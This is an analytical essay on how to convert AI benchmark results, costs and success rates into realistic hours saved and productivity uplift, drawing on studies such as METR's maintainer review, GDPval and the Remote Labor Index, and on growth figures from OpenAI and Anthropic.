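Suppose the example team's current system costs $2 per attempt and completes 50% of a set of code changes, while the seller's new system costs $10 per attempt and completes 70%. For $10 the team could run the current system up to five times on each change. Suppose that, roughly as METR found for GPT-5, the system always succeeds on a third of the changes, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. With up to five attempts, its success rate is

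1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 66%

At an equal spending limit, the new system's advantage is about 4 percentage points instead of 20. The current system would also cost less than the limit, an average of about $5.30 per change, because the team stops once an attempt succeeds. This works only if the team can use automated tests to identify a good result. If an engineer has to read every attempt, their time will probably cost more than the computing, and the new system may be cheaper.

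Results on very hard problems are especially sensitive to the budget. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set of 68 mathematics problems, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) at a fixed budget and reportedly five (7%) across all attempts, at a cost of over $220,000. If the $220,000 covers all the attempts, the five solutions cost at least $44,000 each on average. A competing model that solved four problems at the fixed budget would look worse than Astra if compared with Astra's five, although it would have solved twice as many at the same budget. Even that result would be weak evidence that the competitor is better, because the 95% confidence interval for two successes in 68 runs from about 0.4% to 10%, which includes the rates for four and five successes.

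### Comparing AI with people at equal cost

The same kind of curve can show when it is cheaper to pay a person. METR's "expenditure horizon", published in July 2026, is the budget at which people and AI agents achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which contributors try to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The AI agents' costs included model inference and the graphics processors for their experiments. The project's maintainer judged whether the agents' changes were good enough to merge.

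The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people continued to find improvements. For example, suppose an agent reaches a 1% speedup for $500 and never gets beyond 1.6%. If people would need $4,000 to reach 1.6%, the expenditure horizon is $4,000. Someone with $1,000 to spend should use the agent, while someone with $50,000 should mostly hire people, perhaps after letting the agent find the easy improvements.

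Time horizons show which tasks a model completes, but not how much it spends. The expenditure horizon accounts for spending, but it is narrow evidence because it covers one optimisation project and the agents' curve comes from a single run. Another run or another kind of work could give a very different figure.

### Surrounding software

A seller often releases a new model together with new software around it, such as better tools for searching a codebase. To separate the two, the team needs to test both models with both versions of the software. Suppose it gets these results with one attempt per change:

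| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 40% | 50% |
| New model | 55% | 70% |

The total gain is 30 percentage points. The new software adds 10 points with the current model and 15 with the new one, while the new model adds 15 points with the old software and 20 with the new. There is no single correct way to split this gain between the model and the software, because the new model makes better use of the new software. But if the team can use the new software with its current model, it should compare 70% with 50%. Comparing 70% with 40% would credit the new model with 10 points that the team could have had without switching models.

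Some software, such as the harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, works with only one developer's models. A buyer then has to compare complete products and can't tell how much the model contributed.

### Price per token and price per completed task

Developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that may be a word or part of one. A lower price per token doesn't guarantee cheaper work, because models differ in how many tokens they use and how often they succeed:

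cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

Suppose the team's current system costs $10 per million tokens and uses 200,000 tokens per attempt, which gives the $2 above. At a 50% success rate, each completed change costs $4. If the new system costs $5 per million tokens but uses two million per attempt, each attempt costs $10, and at a 70% success rate each completed change costs about $14. The price per completed change more than triples even though the price per token halves. The new system may complete some changes that the current one never could, so the higher price can still be worth paying.

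Published price trends differ depending on whether they track a fixed score or the most capable models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the token price at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen at once because developers spend more to reach new top scores even as earlier scores get cheaper.

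Only part of the fall came from better algorithms. To estimate that part, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3x a year. This measures how much less computing it takes to run a model on a given task, so it is a different quantity from the 3x for pre-training, even though the figures match.

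Prices also fell unevenly, by 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The 5x to 10x decline applies only to models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. With all models included, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two. A buyer who stays with one supplier could see a much smaller decline.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a slower decline across the wider market. Zhu tracked each model's posted price from month to month and found that prices per token fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. This method misses most of the improvement, because a better model usually enters at about the price of the one it surpasses. Zhu therefore also estimated the change in price at constant capability, which was a fall of about 40% a year, with an interval from 10% to 59%. The average posted price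 per token rose slightly over the period, so all of the capability-adjusted decline came from better models. In the first seven months of 2026, prices showed no measurable decline even after adjusting for capability.

A 40% fall means prices drop by a factor of 1.7 a year, far less than 5 to 10. The studies cover different months, and Gundlach and colleagues focus on the best deals available while Zhu averages over the market. Zhu's result also depends on the capability scale. Removing six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models but greatly reduced the estimated decline under two of the three methods Zhu tried. This illustrates the earlier objection to treating index points as equal steps.

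Zhu concludes that the data do not establish a decline in the price of completed tasks once capability is taken into account, though they don't rule one out either. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. Emberson and Roodman, by contrast, estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, and Zhu says they cannot test it. An employer who needs to know whether finished work has become cheaper should rely on its own bills and completion rates. Its total bill may rise even if each task gets cheaper, since people tend to use more of something when its price falls.

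### Restating a claimed gain at equal cost

The example team can restate the seller's claim as follows.

1. Run both systems on the team's recently finished code changes, as in the test described earlier, with the best software available for each.
2. Record what every attempt costs at the prices the team actually pays, including attempts that fail.
3. Set a spending limit per change and let each system use it as well as it can, through longer reasoning or repeated attempts.
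4. Repeat the test at a lower and a higher limit, because the system that is better at $10 may be worse at $2.
5. Report the success rates at equal spending, and also what each system spends to reach the same success rate.

With the figures used above, the claimed gain shrinks at each correction:

| Comparison | Current system | New system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's comparison, with different software | 40% | 70% | 1.75x |
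| Same software, one attempt each | 50% | 70% | 1.40x |
| Same software, up to $10 per change | 66% | 70% | 1.07x |

The new system may still be worth adopting at a ratio of 1.07. On the team's 40 changes a week, it would complete about 28 for $400, and the current system about 26 for $212. The extra changes cost a little over $100 each, which is probably less than the team pays an engineer for the four hours it takes to code a change by hand. If the team can't sort good attempts from bad ones automatically, the second row applies instead, and the new system completes eight more changes a week for an extra $320, or $40 each.

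## Turning success rates into hours saved

The hours saved are the time the tasks would take by hand minus the time people spend instructing the AI system, checking its results and redoing the failures.

### Expected time per task

Suppose an engineer gives a task to an AI system, checks the result and, if the attempt has failed, does the task by hand. Let *H* be the time the task takes by hand, *c* the time the engineer spends instructing and checking, and *p* the chance of success. The engineer spends *c* every time, and *H* as well when the attempt fails, so

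expected time = *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*

speedup = *H* / [*c* + (1 − *p*)*H*]

On the example team, coding a change by hand takes 4 hours. If instructing the AI and checking its work take 1 hour together, a 75% success rate gives an expected time of 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2 hours, a 2x speedup. At 50% success, the expected time is 3 hours and the speedup is 1.3x. These figures cover only the coding, and a colleague still spends 2 hours reviewing each finished change.

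| Success rate | Expected coding time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 hours | 0.8x |
| 25% | 4 hours | 1x |
| 50% | 3 hours | 1.3x |
| 75% | 2 hours | 2x |
| 90% | 1.4 hours | 2.9x |
| 100% | 1 hour | 4x |

Using AI saves time only if *p* is greater than *c*/*H*, which is 25% here. The speedup can't exceed *H*/*c*, or 4x, because even a perfect result takes an hour to request and check.

Speedup therefore grows much more slowly than the time horizon. On the success curve for Claude Opus 4.5, a horizon of 289 minutes gives a 53% chance of success on a four-hour task. The expected time is then 2.9 hours, a speedup of 1.4x. A horizon eight times as long, about 38.5 hours, raises the chance of success to 79% and the speedup to 2.2x. A 3x speedup would take a 92% success rate, which on the same curve requires a horizon about 50 times the original.

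Cutting the time spent on instructing and checking can be an easier way to reach the same speedup. If the engineer needed only 30 minutes for both, the system with the 38.5-hour horizon would already give a speedup of about 3x. Spending more time on instructions can also save time overall, but only if it raises the success rate enough. For a four-hour change, an extra half hour of instructing has to raise the success rate by more than 12.5 percentage points, since 0.125 × 4 hours is half an hour.

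### The same calculation for professional tasks

OpenAI used nearly the same formula for GDPval, its benchmark of work from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals wrote tasks from their own jobs, and other experts then compared the AI's result with a professional's without knowing which was which. On a set of 220 tasks, a professional took 404 minutes on average to complete a task, and an expert took 109 minutes to review a result.

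GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professionals when Patwardhan and colleagues compared only the time each took to produce a result, so it needed about 4.5 minutes. But experts preferred its work to the professional's only 39% of the time. If someone reviews every result and redoes the other 61%, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

which is a speedup of 1.12x.

| Model | Ratio of production times | Share preferred to the professional's work | Speedup after review and redoing |
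|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 327x | 12.5% | 0.87x |
| o4-mini | 186x | 29.1% | 1.02x |
| o3 | 161x | 35.2% | 1.08x |
| GPT-5 | 90x | 39.0% | 1.12x |

Ranking the models by how fast they produce a result gives the reverse of the correct order. GPT-4o is the fastest, but it makes the professional slower because its success rate is far below the 28% break-even rate.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts these results with OpenAI's GDPval announcement, which described leading models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. Doubling GPT-5's success rate from 39% to 78% would raise its speedup only to 2.0x. Even if experts preferred every result, review time alone would cap the speedup at 3.6x.

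The 1.12x figure may be too low for many employers, because work can be usable without being better than a professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate the results that lost, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". An employer who redid only bad and catastrophic work would redo about 18% of the tasks and get a speedup of about 2.2x. This average speedup doesn't account for the harm a catastrophic mistake could do if the reviewer missed it.

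The calculation leaves out the time spent writing the instructions, which were unusually complete. If writing them took 44 minutes per task, GPT-5 would save no time under the stricter standard. The 109 minutes of review is also uncertain, since it comes from graders seeing a task for the first time, and someone who knew the job might be quicker.

Newer models are much more capable than GPT-5, but their published results are harder to convert into hours. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ran its own version of GDPval and found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means evaluators would prefer the older model's work in about 56% of comparisons. An Elo difference doesn't measure how much of either model's work a client would accept, so it can't replace *p* in the formula.

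### Partly usable work, repeated attempts and missed faults

The formula assumes that failed work is worthless and that checking catches every failure. Engineers can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again. If a repair takes half as long as coding the change by hand, the team's expected time at 50% success falls from 3 hours to 2. AI would then save time even if every attempt failed, because an hour of instructing and checking plus two hours of repair is less than the four hours needed to code the change by hand. But if an engineer spends an hour trying to rescue each failed attempt before giving up and coding the change by hand, the expected time at 50% success rises from 3 hours to 3.5.

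Trying again looks attractive if every attempt has the same chance of success. With a 50% chance each time and another hour to instruct and check the second attempt, the expected time is

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) = 2.5 hours

or half an hour less than with one attempt. In practice the tasks that fail once are more likely to fail again. If the changes follow the pattern METR found for GPT-5, with a third always succeeding, a third always failing and the rest succeeding half the time, five out of six second attempts fail and the expected time rises to about 3.2 hours. The engineer should start coding after the first failure, unless the system's mistake suggests better instructions. The same problem affects a higher GDPval figure of 1.39x for GPT-5, which Patwardhan and colleagues calculated by assuming that people keep trying until the model succeeds and that its chances never change.

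Missed faults make AI look faster than it is. Suppose the team's system succeeds 75% of the time and engineers catch only 80% of its failures. They redo 20% of the changes instead of 25%, so the measured time falls from 2 hours to 1.8 and the apparent speedup rises to 2.2x. But 5% of the changes go out with a fault. If each one takes ten hours to fix later, the true average is 2.3 hours per change and the speedup is 1.7x.

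Lijo proposes reporting a break-even defect cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the number of extra faults per task. The team saves 2.2 hours per change and lets through 0.05 extra faults, assuming that hand-coded changes have none, so its break-even is 44 hours per fault. A fault in a rarely used settings page probably does less damage than that, while one that stops customers from paying could do far more. The team can therefore decide where to use the system without an exact figure for every fault.

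How long people check also depends on how reliable they think the system is. Lijo models checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up a fault. A tenfold fall in the error rate then lets a well-informed worker cut checking by 2.3 times the average time it takes to find an existing fault. If that average is ten minutes on the example team, reducing the failure rate from 25% to 2.5% would save 23 minutes of checking. The hour of instructing and checking would shrink to 37 minutes, so a tenfold fall in failures would raise the 4x ceiling only to 6.5x.

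In the model, better AI also makes checked work faster but no more accurate, because people check less as errors become rarer. Accuracy improves only once errors are so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's example, where finding a fault takes five minutes on average and missing one wastes ten hours, that point is an error rate of about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that a system's error rate is that low, a team would have to check 352 outputs and find no errors. These exact results depend on the assumed form of the search and don't hold for some other plausible forms.

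A worker who trusts the system too much finishes sooner and misses more errors. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. When the reviewer was given a tenth of the true error rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment had no human participants, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in an office.

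### Adjusting for the mix of tasks

A failure on a long task loses more hours than a failure on a short one, so each task should count toward the formula's success rate in proportion to the time it takes by hand. Suppose the example team's 40 weekly changes total 160 hours of coding and include many small changes and a few very large ones. The success rates below come from the curve for a 289-minute horizon, and instructing and checking take a quarter of the time a change takes by hand, as they do for the four-hour change.

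| Change | Number a week | Hours by hand | Success rate | Hours with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | 20 | 71% | 10.8 | 1.9x |
| 4 hours | 15 | 60 | 53% | 43.2 | 1.4x |
| 16 hours | 5 | 80 | 33% | 73.6 | 1.1x |
| All | 40 | 160 | 45% (weighted by hours) | 127.6 | 1.25x |

The system completes about 60% of the changes, but those changes make up only 45% of the coding hours. Putting 60% into the formula would give a speedup of 1.5x instead of 1.25x. The five largest changes account for half of the coding time but only a fifth of the time saved.

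Tasks of the same length also differ in how clearly they are described. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. Most requests at work are probably closer to the short version, and a team that measures success only on well-described tasks should not apply that success rate to vague ones.

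An average can also hide tasks that people should do by hand. If the system succeeds on 45% of the well-described 16-hour changes and 21% of the vague ones, and the two groups are equal in size, the average is still 33%. But 21% is below the break-even rate, so engineers should code the vague changes themselves or describe them properly first. Coding them by hand would save only 1.6 hours a week in this example. A team with a lot of vague work would save more, if its engineers can tell beforehand which changes are likely to fail.

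A 50% success rate can be useful when someone checks every result, but unchecked work needs a much higher one. On the Opus 4.5 curve, the horizon falls from 289 minutes at 50% success to 27 minutes at 80% and about two minutes at 95%. The right horizon for an estimate therefore depends on how many failures are acceptable, and the usual 50% figure greatly overstates what people can hand over without checking.

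### Passing a test and doing usable work

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainer study, provides the best measurement of the gap between passing automated tests and being good enough to merge. It found that about half of the test-passing changes were unacceptable.

The four maintainers came from three open-source projects, and the changes addressed 95 real issues from SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI system had written a change. The maintainers approved only 68% of the 47 previously accepted human-written changes they reviewed, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with a 34% approval rate would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. The models' adjusted scores were still an average of 24 percentage points lower than their automated test scores.

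Some rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the written issue may never mention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when METR counted passed tests, but only about 8 minutes when it counted the maintainers' approvals. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks, but METR considers the existence of a large gap its most reliable finding about horizons.

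For the example team, this correction can remove most of the gain. Suppose the seller's 75% success rate is the share of changes that pass the tests, and only half of those are good enough to merge. The true success rate is then 37.5%, the expected time is 3.5 hours, and the speedup is 1.1x instead of 2x. Now suppose engineers can repair each change that passes the tests but isn't good enough to merge in 2 hours, and only code from scratch when a change fails the tests. The expected time is then 2.75 hours and the speedup is 1.5x.

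The gap between passing tests and getting maintainers' approval may be smaller for newer systems. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement maintainers saw was in code quality. However, METR found some evidence that approval rates were rising more slowly than test scores, though this depended on which models it included. A buyer should measure the gap on its own code instead of assuming that half of the passing changes are unusable.

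The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance work, also uses acceptance as its standard. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* for the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from 358 freelancers and include animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. The freelancers spent an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

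The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index launched in October 2025. The record had risen to 15.8% by July 2026 and 41.3% by 10 November. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) attributes the 41.3% to Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. With 240 projects, the margin of error on the top score is about 6 percentage points, so Claude Fable 5.2's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

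Part of the rise since launch comes from more generous test conditions. The first agents had a budget of up to $30 per project. For the July results, reported in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, and a separate AI critic reviewed the work so that the agent could revise it. An employer can use the same methods but has to include their cost when comparing systems.

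The July results also show that the success curve based on task length doesn't apply to all kinds of work, since success across the index did not fall as projects took people longer. A model could take minutes to finish digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music. An employer with such varied work should measure success by type of task and use the time people take only to weight the results.

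Checking this work is difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its results matched human ratings of older models. On newer models, it accepted far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a realistic picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was malformed. A client would have had to open the 3D model to notice. Many early failures, such as missing files and videos that ended too soon, were easier to spot, so checking may take longer as obvious mistakes disappear.

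The index doesn't measure how long a client would spend instructing the AI and checking its work, but the formula gives the limit above which AI saves no time. At a 41.3% success rate, AI saves time on a median 11.5-hour project only if instructing and checking take less than about 4 hours 45 minutes. At the 2.5% success rate of October 2025, the limit was 17 minutes. If checking takes 27% of the time needed to do the project by hand, as reviewing did in GDPval, and instructing takes no time, a 41.3% success rate gives a speedup of about 1.2x.

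Even this may be too high for ordinary jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval to accompany real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client. If someone has to work out what the client wants before the AI can start, that time belongs in *c*. On a median project, each extra hour of it raises the break-even success rate by almost nine percentage points.

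## Allowing for changes in which tasks people do

The example team's speedup is 1.25x if it keeps doing the same 40 changes a week, which take 127.6 hours of coding with AI instead of 160. In practice, people do more of the tasks that AI has made quicker, so the speedup depends on whether the task list is from before or after they started using AI.

Suppose the team spends the 32.4 hours it saves on more one-hour changes, which now take 0.54 hours each. If reviewers can keep up, it finishes 60 more, and its weekly total rises from 40 changes to 100. These 100 changes would take 220 hours to code by hand and take 160 with AI, a speedup of 1.38x. The number of finished changes rises 2.5-fold, far more than either speedup, because all the added changes are small.

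### Three measures of uplift

In May 2026 METR proposed separate names for the quantities that people mix up here:

- *Uplift on old tasks* is the time that the pre-AI task list takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI.
- *Uplift on new tasks* is the same ratio for the tasks people choose once they have AI, including any they still do by hand.
- *Uplift in value* is another name for the value multiplier.

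Let *t* be the time a task takes without AI and *t′* the time it takes with AI. Let *x* be the number of times someone does the task before AI and *x′* the number afterwards. Adding up over all tasks,

uplift on old tasks = Σ*tx* / Σ*t′x*

uplift on new tasks = Σ*tx′* / Σ*t′x′*

In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, and so now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day.

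The old list took eight hours and would now take six, an uplift of 8/6 = 1.33x. The new list takes eight hours and would take twelve without AI, an uplift of 12/8 = 1.5x. To calculate the uplift in value, METR assumes that

value = √(documents × pull requests)

so that each extra pull request is worth less if the number of documents stays the same. Value rises from √16 = 4 to √32 = 5.66, or 1.41x. With this formula, splitting the day evenly is the best choice both before and after AI.

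In a more extreme version, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The engineer goes from completing four documents and 0.8 pull requests a day to completing four of each. With AI, the old list takes 4.8 hours instead of 8. The new list takes 8 hours with AI and would take 24 by hand. The value of the day's work rises from √3.2 to √16.

| Speedup on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
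|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x (+33%) | 1.41x (+41%) | 1.50x (+50%) |
| 5x | 1.67x (+67%) | 2.24x (+124%) | 3.00x (+200%) |
| 10x | 1.82x (+82%) | 3.16x (+216%) | 5.50x (+450%) |

The last row extends METR's example to a 10x speedup, which is what the example team's seller claims. The choice of task list barely affects the answer when AI makes some tasks twice as fast, but it changes the answer by a factor of three when AI makes them ten times as fast.

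Uplift on old tasks is the lowest because it leaves out the benefit of switching to tasks that now take less time. In the 2x case, the engineer needs six hours to repeat the old list with AI, but could produce equally valuable work in 5.7 hours by writing fewer documents and more pull requests. Uplift on new tasks is the highest because it is calculated as if someone without AI would choose the same mix as someone with it. An engineer without AI would need twelve hours for the new list, but could produce the same value in 11.3 hours with a more even mix.

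### The parallel with price indices

Statisticians face the same problem when they measure the cost of living. If chicken gets cheaper and beef does not, people buy more chicken, so the change in the cost of a weekly shop depends on which basket the statistician prices. A Laspeyres index uses the basket from before the price change, and a Paasche index uses the one from after it. In 1924 the economist A. A. Konüs showed that, under certain conditions, the true change in the cost of a given standard of living lies between the two.

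*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical note that accompanies METR's post, applies this result to time instead of money. In the 2x example, the time needed to do the old list falls to 0.75 of its former level (Laspeyres), the time needed to do the new list falls to 0.67 (Paasche), and the time needed to produce a given amount of value falls to 0.71 (Konüs). Each uplift is one divided by the corresponding number.

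Someone who knows only the two bounds can use their geometric mean, called a Fisher index, as a compromise. In METR's example, it happens to equal the uplift in value exactly. For the example team, it gives √(1.25 × 1.38) = 1.31x, a reasonable central estimate if the extra small changes were worth making.

### When the ordering fails

The proof assumes that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks and know how much AI speeds up each one. They often don't, as METR's early 2025 trial found. Suppose the engineer believes AI speeds up pull requests, but each one actually takes 1.25 hours with AI instead of one hour by hand. The uplift on old tasks is then 8/9 = 0.89x. The engineer therefore shifts to spending two hours on documents and six on pull requests, and finishes 2 documents and 4.8 pull requests. That work would take 6.8 hours by hand, so the uplift on new tasks is 0.85x, lower than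 on old tasks. Value falls to 0.77x, below both uplifts.

The proof also assumes that doubling every kind of output doubles the total value. This assumption fails for the translator in the first section, whose uplift was 1.6x on both task lists but whose income rose only 1.3x. Cunningham and Whitfill also define uplift in value as the hours needed to reach a given value without AI divided by the hours needed with it. She earned $2,600 in 40 hours with AI and would have needed 64 hours without it, so her uplift by that definition is still 1.6x, but 1.3x is the relevant figure for an employer who cares about income.

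METR adds that people may use AI on a task in order to learn, even if it slows them down today, and that there is no standard way to divide a day's work into tasks. The two bounds are therefore a useful check on an estimate, but they don't guarantee that it is correct.

### Cadillac tasks

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick, and it adds much less value than the time saving suggests. Cunningham and Whitfill give an example from one of their own lives: he started building apps for his own use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would have taken months by hand, and even with earlier AI tools, they weren't worth the effort. He judged the gain in value to be modest despite the large time saving.

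Suppose an engineer on the example team spends 38 hours on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up, and two hours getting an agent to build an internal dashboard that would take 100 hours by hand. The uplift on new tasks is (38 + 100)/40 = 3.45x, while the uplift on old tasks is 1x.

The team's earlier choices help narrow this range. Nobody built the dashboard by hand, so it was worth less than 100 hours of ordinary work. If last year's AI system could have built it with ten hours of an engineer's time and the team still chose not to build it, it was worth less than ten hours. Since the engineer was willing to spend two hours on it, it was probably worth at least two. The week's output is then worth between 40 and 48 hours of ordinary work, and the value multiplier is between 1x and 1.2x.

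A demand curve shows why the error can be so large. It plots how many times people would do a task against the time the task takes. When that time falls, the value gained is the area under the curve between the old time and the new one. Uplift on old tasks corresponds to the time saved per task multiplied by the old number of tasks, and uplift on new tasks to the same saving multiplied by the new number. For a Cadillac task, the old number is close to zero and the new one is large, so the new-task figure can exceed the true gain by an arbitrarily large factor.

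A new task is not necessarily a Cadillac task. If the dashboard had been worth 90 hours of ordinary work, the team would still have been right not to build it by hand, and AI would have created a gain of 88 hours. OpenAI reports that more than a quarter of the work its business staff did with Codex, its coding agent, was engineering or coding. Some of that may be low-value work that nobody would have missed, and some may be useful work that engineers never had time for. We can't tell these apart from the share alone.

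Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common, and that they partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times more productive while national productivity grows only modestly. This is plausible, and it fits METR's survey, where respondents reported larger gains in speed than in value. But nobody has measured what share of AI-assisted work these tasks make up.

### Demand for AI itself

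AI developers often cite growth in tokens, users or revenue as a sign of progress. These figures measure how much people use AI, which depends on what the models can do but also on price, adoption and how much computing power the developer can supply.

The effect of price depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use caused by a 1% fall in price. If the elasticity *e* is constant,

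growth in use = (old price / new price)^*e*

growth in spending = (old price / new price)^(*e* − 1)

If the price per task falls tenfold and the models don't improve, then with an elasticity of 1.2, use rises by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16, and spending rises by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6.

| Elasticity of demand | Growth in use | Growth in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2x | 0.3x |
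| 1.0 | 10x | 1x |
| 1.2 | 16x | 1.6x |
| 1.5 | 32x | 3.2x |
| 2.0 | 100x | 10x |

An elasticity near 1.2 is realistic over short periods. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary estimates of just above one, based on records of software requests to language models. The elasticity over several years may be higher, because companies need time to build products around a cheaper model.

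Suppose a company reports that its token use has risen 50-fold in a year, during which the price per task fell tenfold and the number of users doubled. At an elasticity of 1.2, price and adoption account for 16 × 2 = 32-fold growth. The remaining factor of 1.6 combines the effects of better models, longer reasoning per task and looser usage limits. At an elasticity of 1.5, price and adoption would account for more than the whole rise. The remaining factor is therefore too sensitive to the assumed elasticity to measure capability.

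Price and capability are also hard to separate. According to a seminar summary from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), the average price customers paid stayed fairly flat while the price of a given level of intelligence fell, which suggests that many customers moved to better models instead of paying less. If a better model halves the cost of a completed task, an analyst can count that as a price cut or as a capability gain, but counting it as both would count the effect twice.

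How much people use a model sometimes depends more on supply than on demand. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes demand growing faster than capacity and a 20% cut in the cost of serving models. If that saving lets the same hardware handle 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many requests, and customers are already waiting, use rises by 25% with no change in the model or its price.

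### OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth figures

OpenAI's July model announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reported that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Token use by the company's internal agents grew about 22-fold over the same period. OpenAI notes that these figures alone do not measure research progress.

A share can grow 100-fold only if it starts at 1% or less. Coding inference could have gone from 0.01% of research compute to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would be a much larger shift. The growth also can't continue for long, because a share can't exceed 100%. Some of the rise may come from larger models that use more compute per token, which would help explain why the share grew faster than the number of tokens. The number of tasks may also have grown by less than the 22-fold rise in tokens. If twice as many users each delegated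 2.75 times as many tasks, and each task used four times as many tokens, tokens would rise 22-fold but tasks only 5.5-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues treat the 100-fold figure as growth in one input to research, and weight each input's growth by its share of spending. If coding inference averaged 2% of research spending over the six months, a 100-fold increase would raise total research effort by a factor of 100^0.02, or about 10%. At 5%, total research effort would rise by 26%. OpenAI has not published the share, which Cunningham and colleagues think is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

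Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay. Willison (2026) noticed that most of the rise came after late July and guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a capability gain probably increased use, but a higher price per token would also raise the dollar figure. OpenAI also counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, in which an agent could produce much more or much less than a person does in a day.

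The same report contains a small piece of better evidence. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of OpenAI's main internal channels, and OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel that received those requests instead. This drop suggests that agents were solving problems people already had, which a rise in token use cannot show. The evidence is still indirect because OpenAI did not measure how much faster the research went.

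Anthropic's most quoted growth figure comes from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May 2026 that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year "and yet we saw 80x", as VentureBeat reported. The figure is annualised, so it shows how much Anthropic would grow in a year if the first quarter's pace continued. Revenue and usage therefore roughly tripled in the quarter, since 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that annualised revenue tripled to $30 billion, which fits this reading, although its title suggests that the 80-fold growth happened within the quarter.

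Growth then slowed to 2.45x in a quarter, or 36x annualised, as revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026) to $11.6 billion in the second (The Tribune, *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, 2026). Growth over a full year was lower still. First-half revenue grew 14x, from $1.16 billion in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*) to $16.3 billion in 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026).

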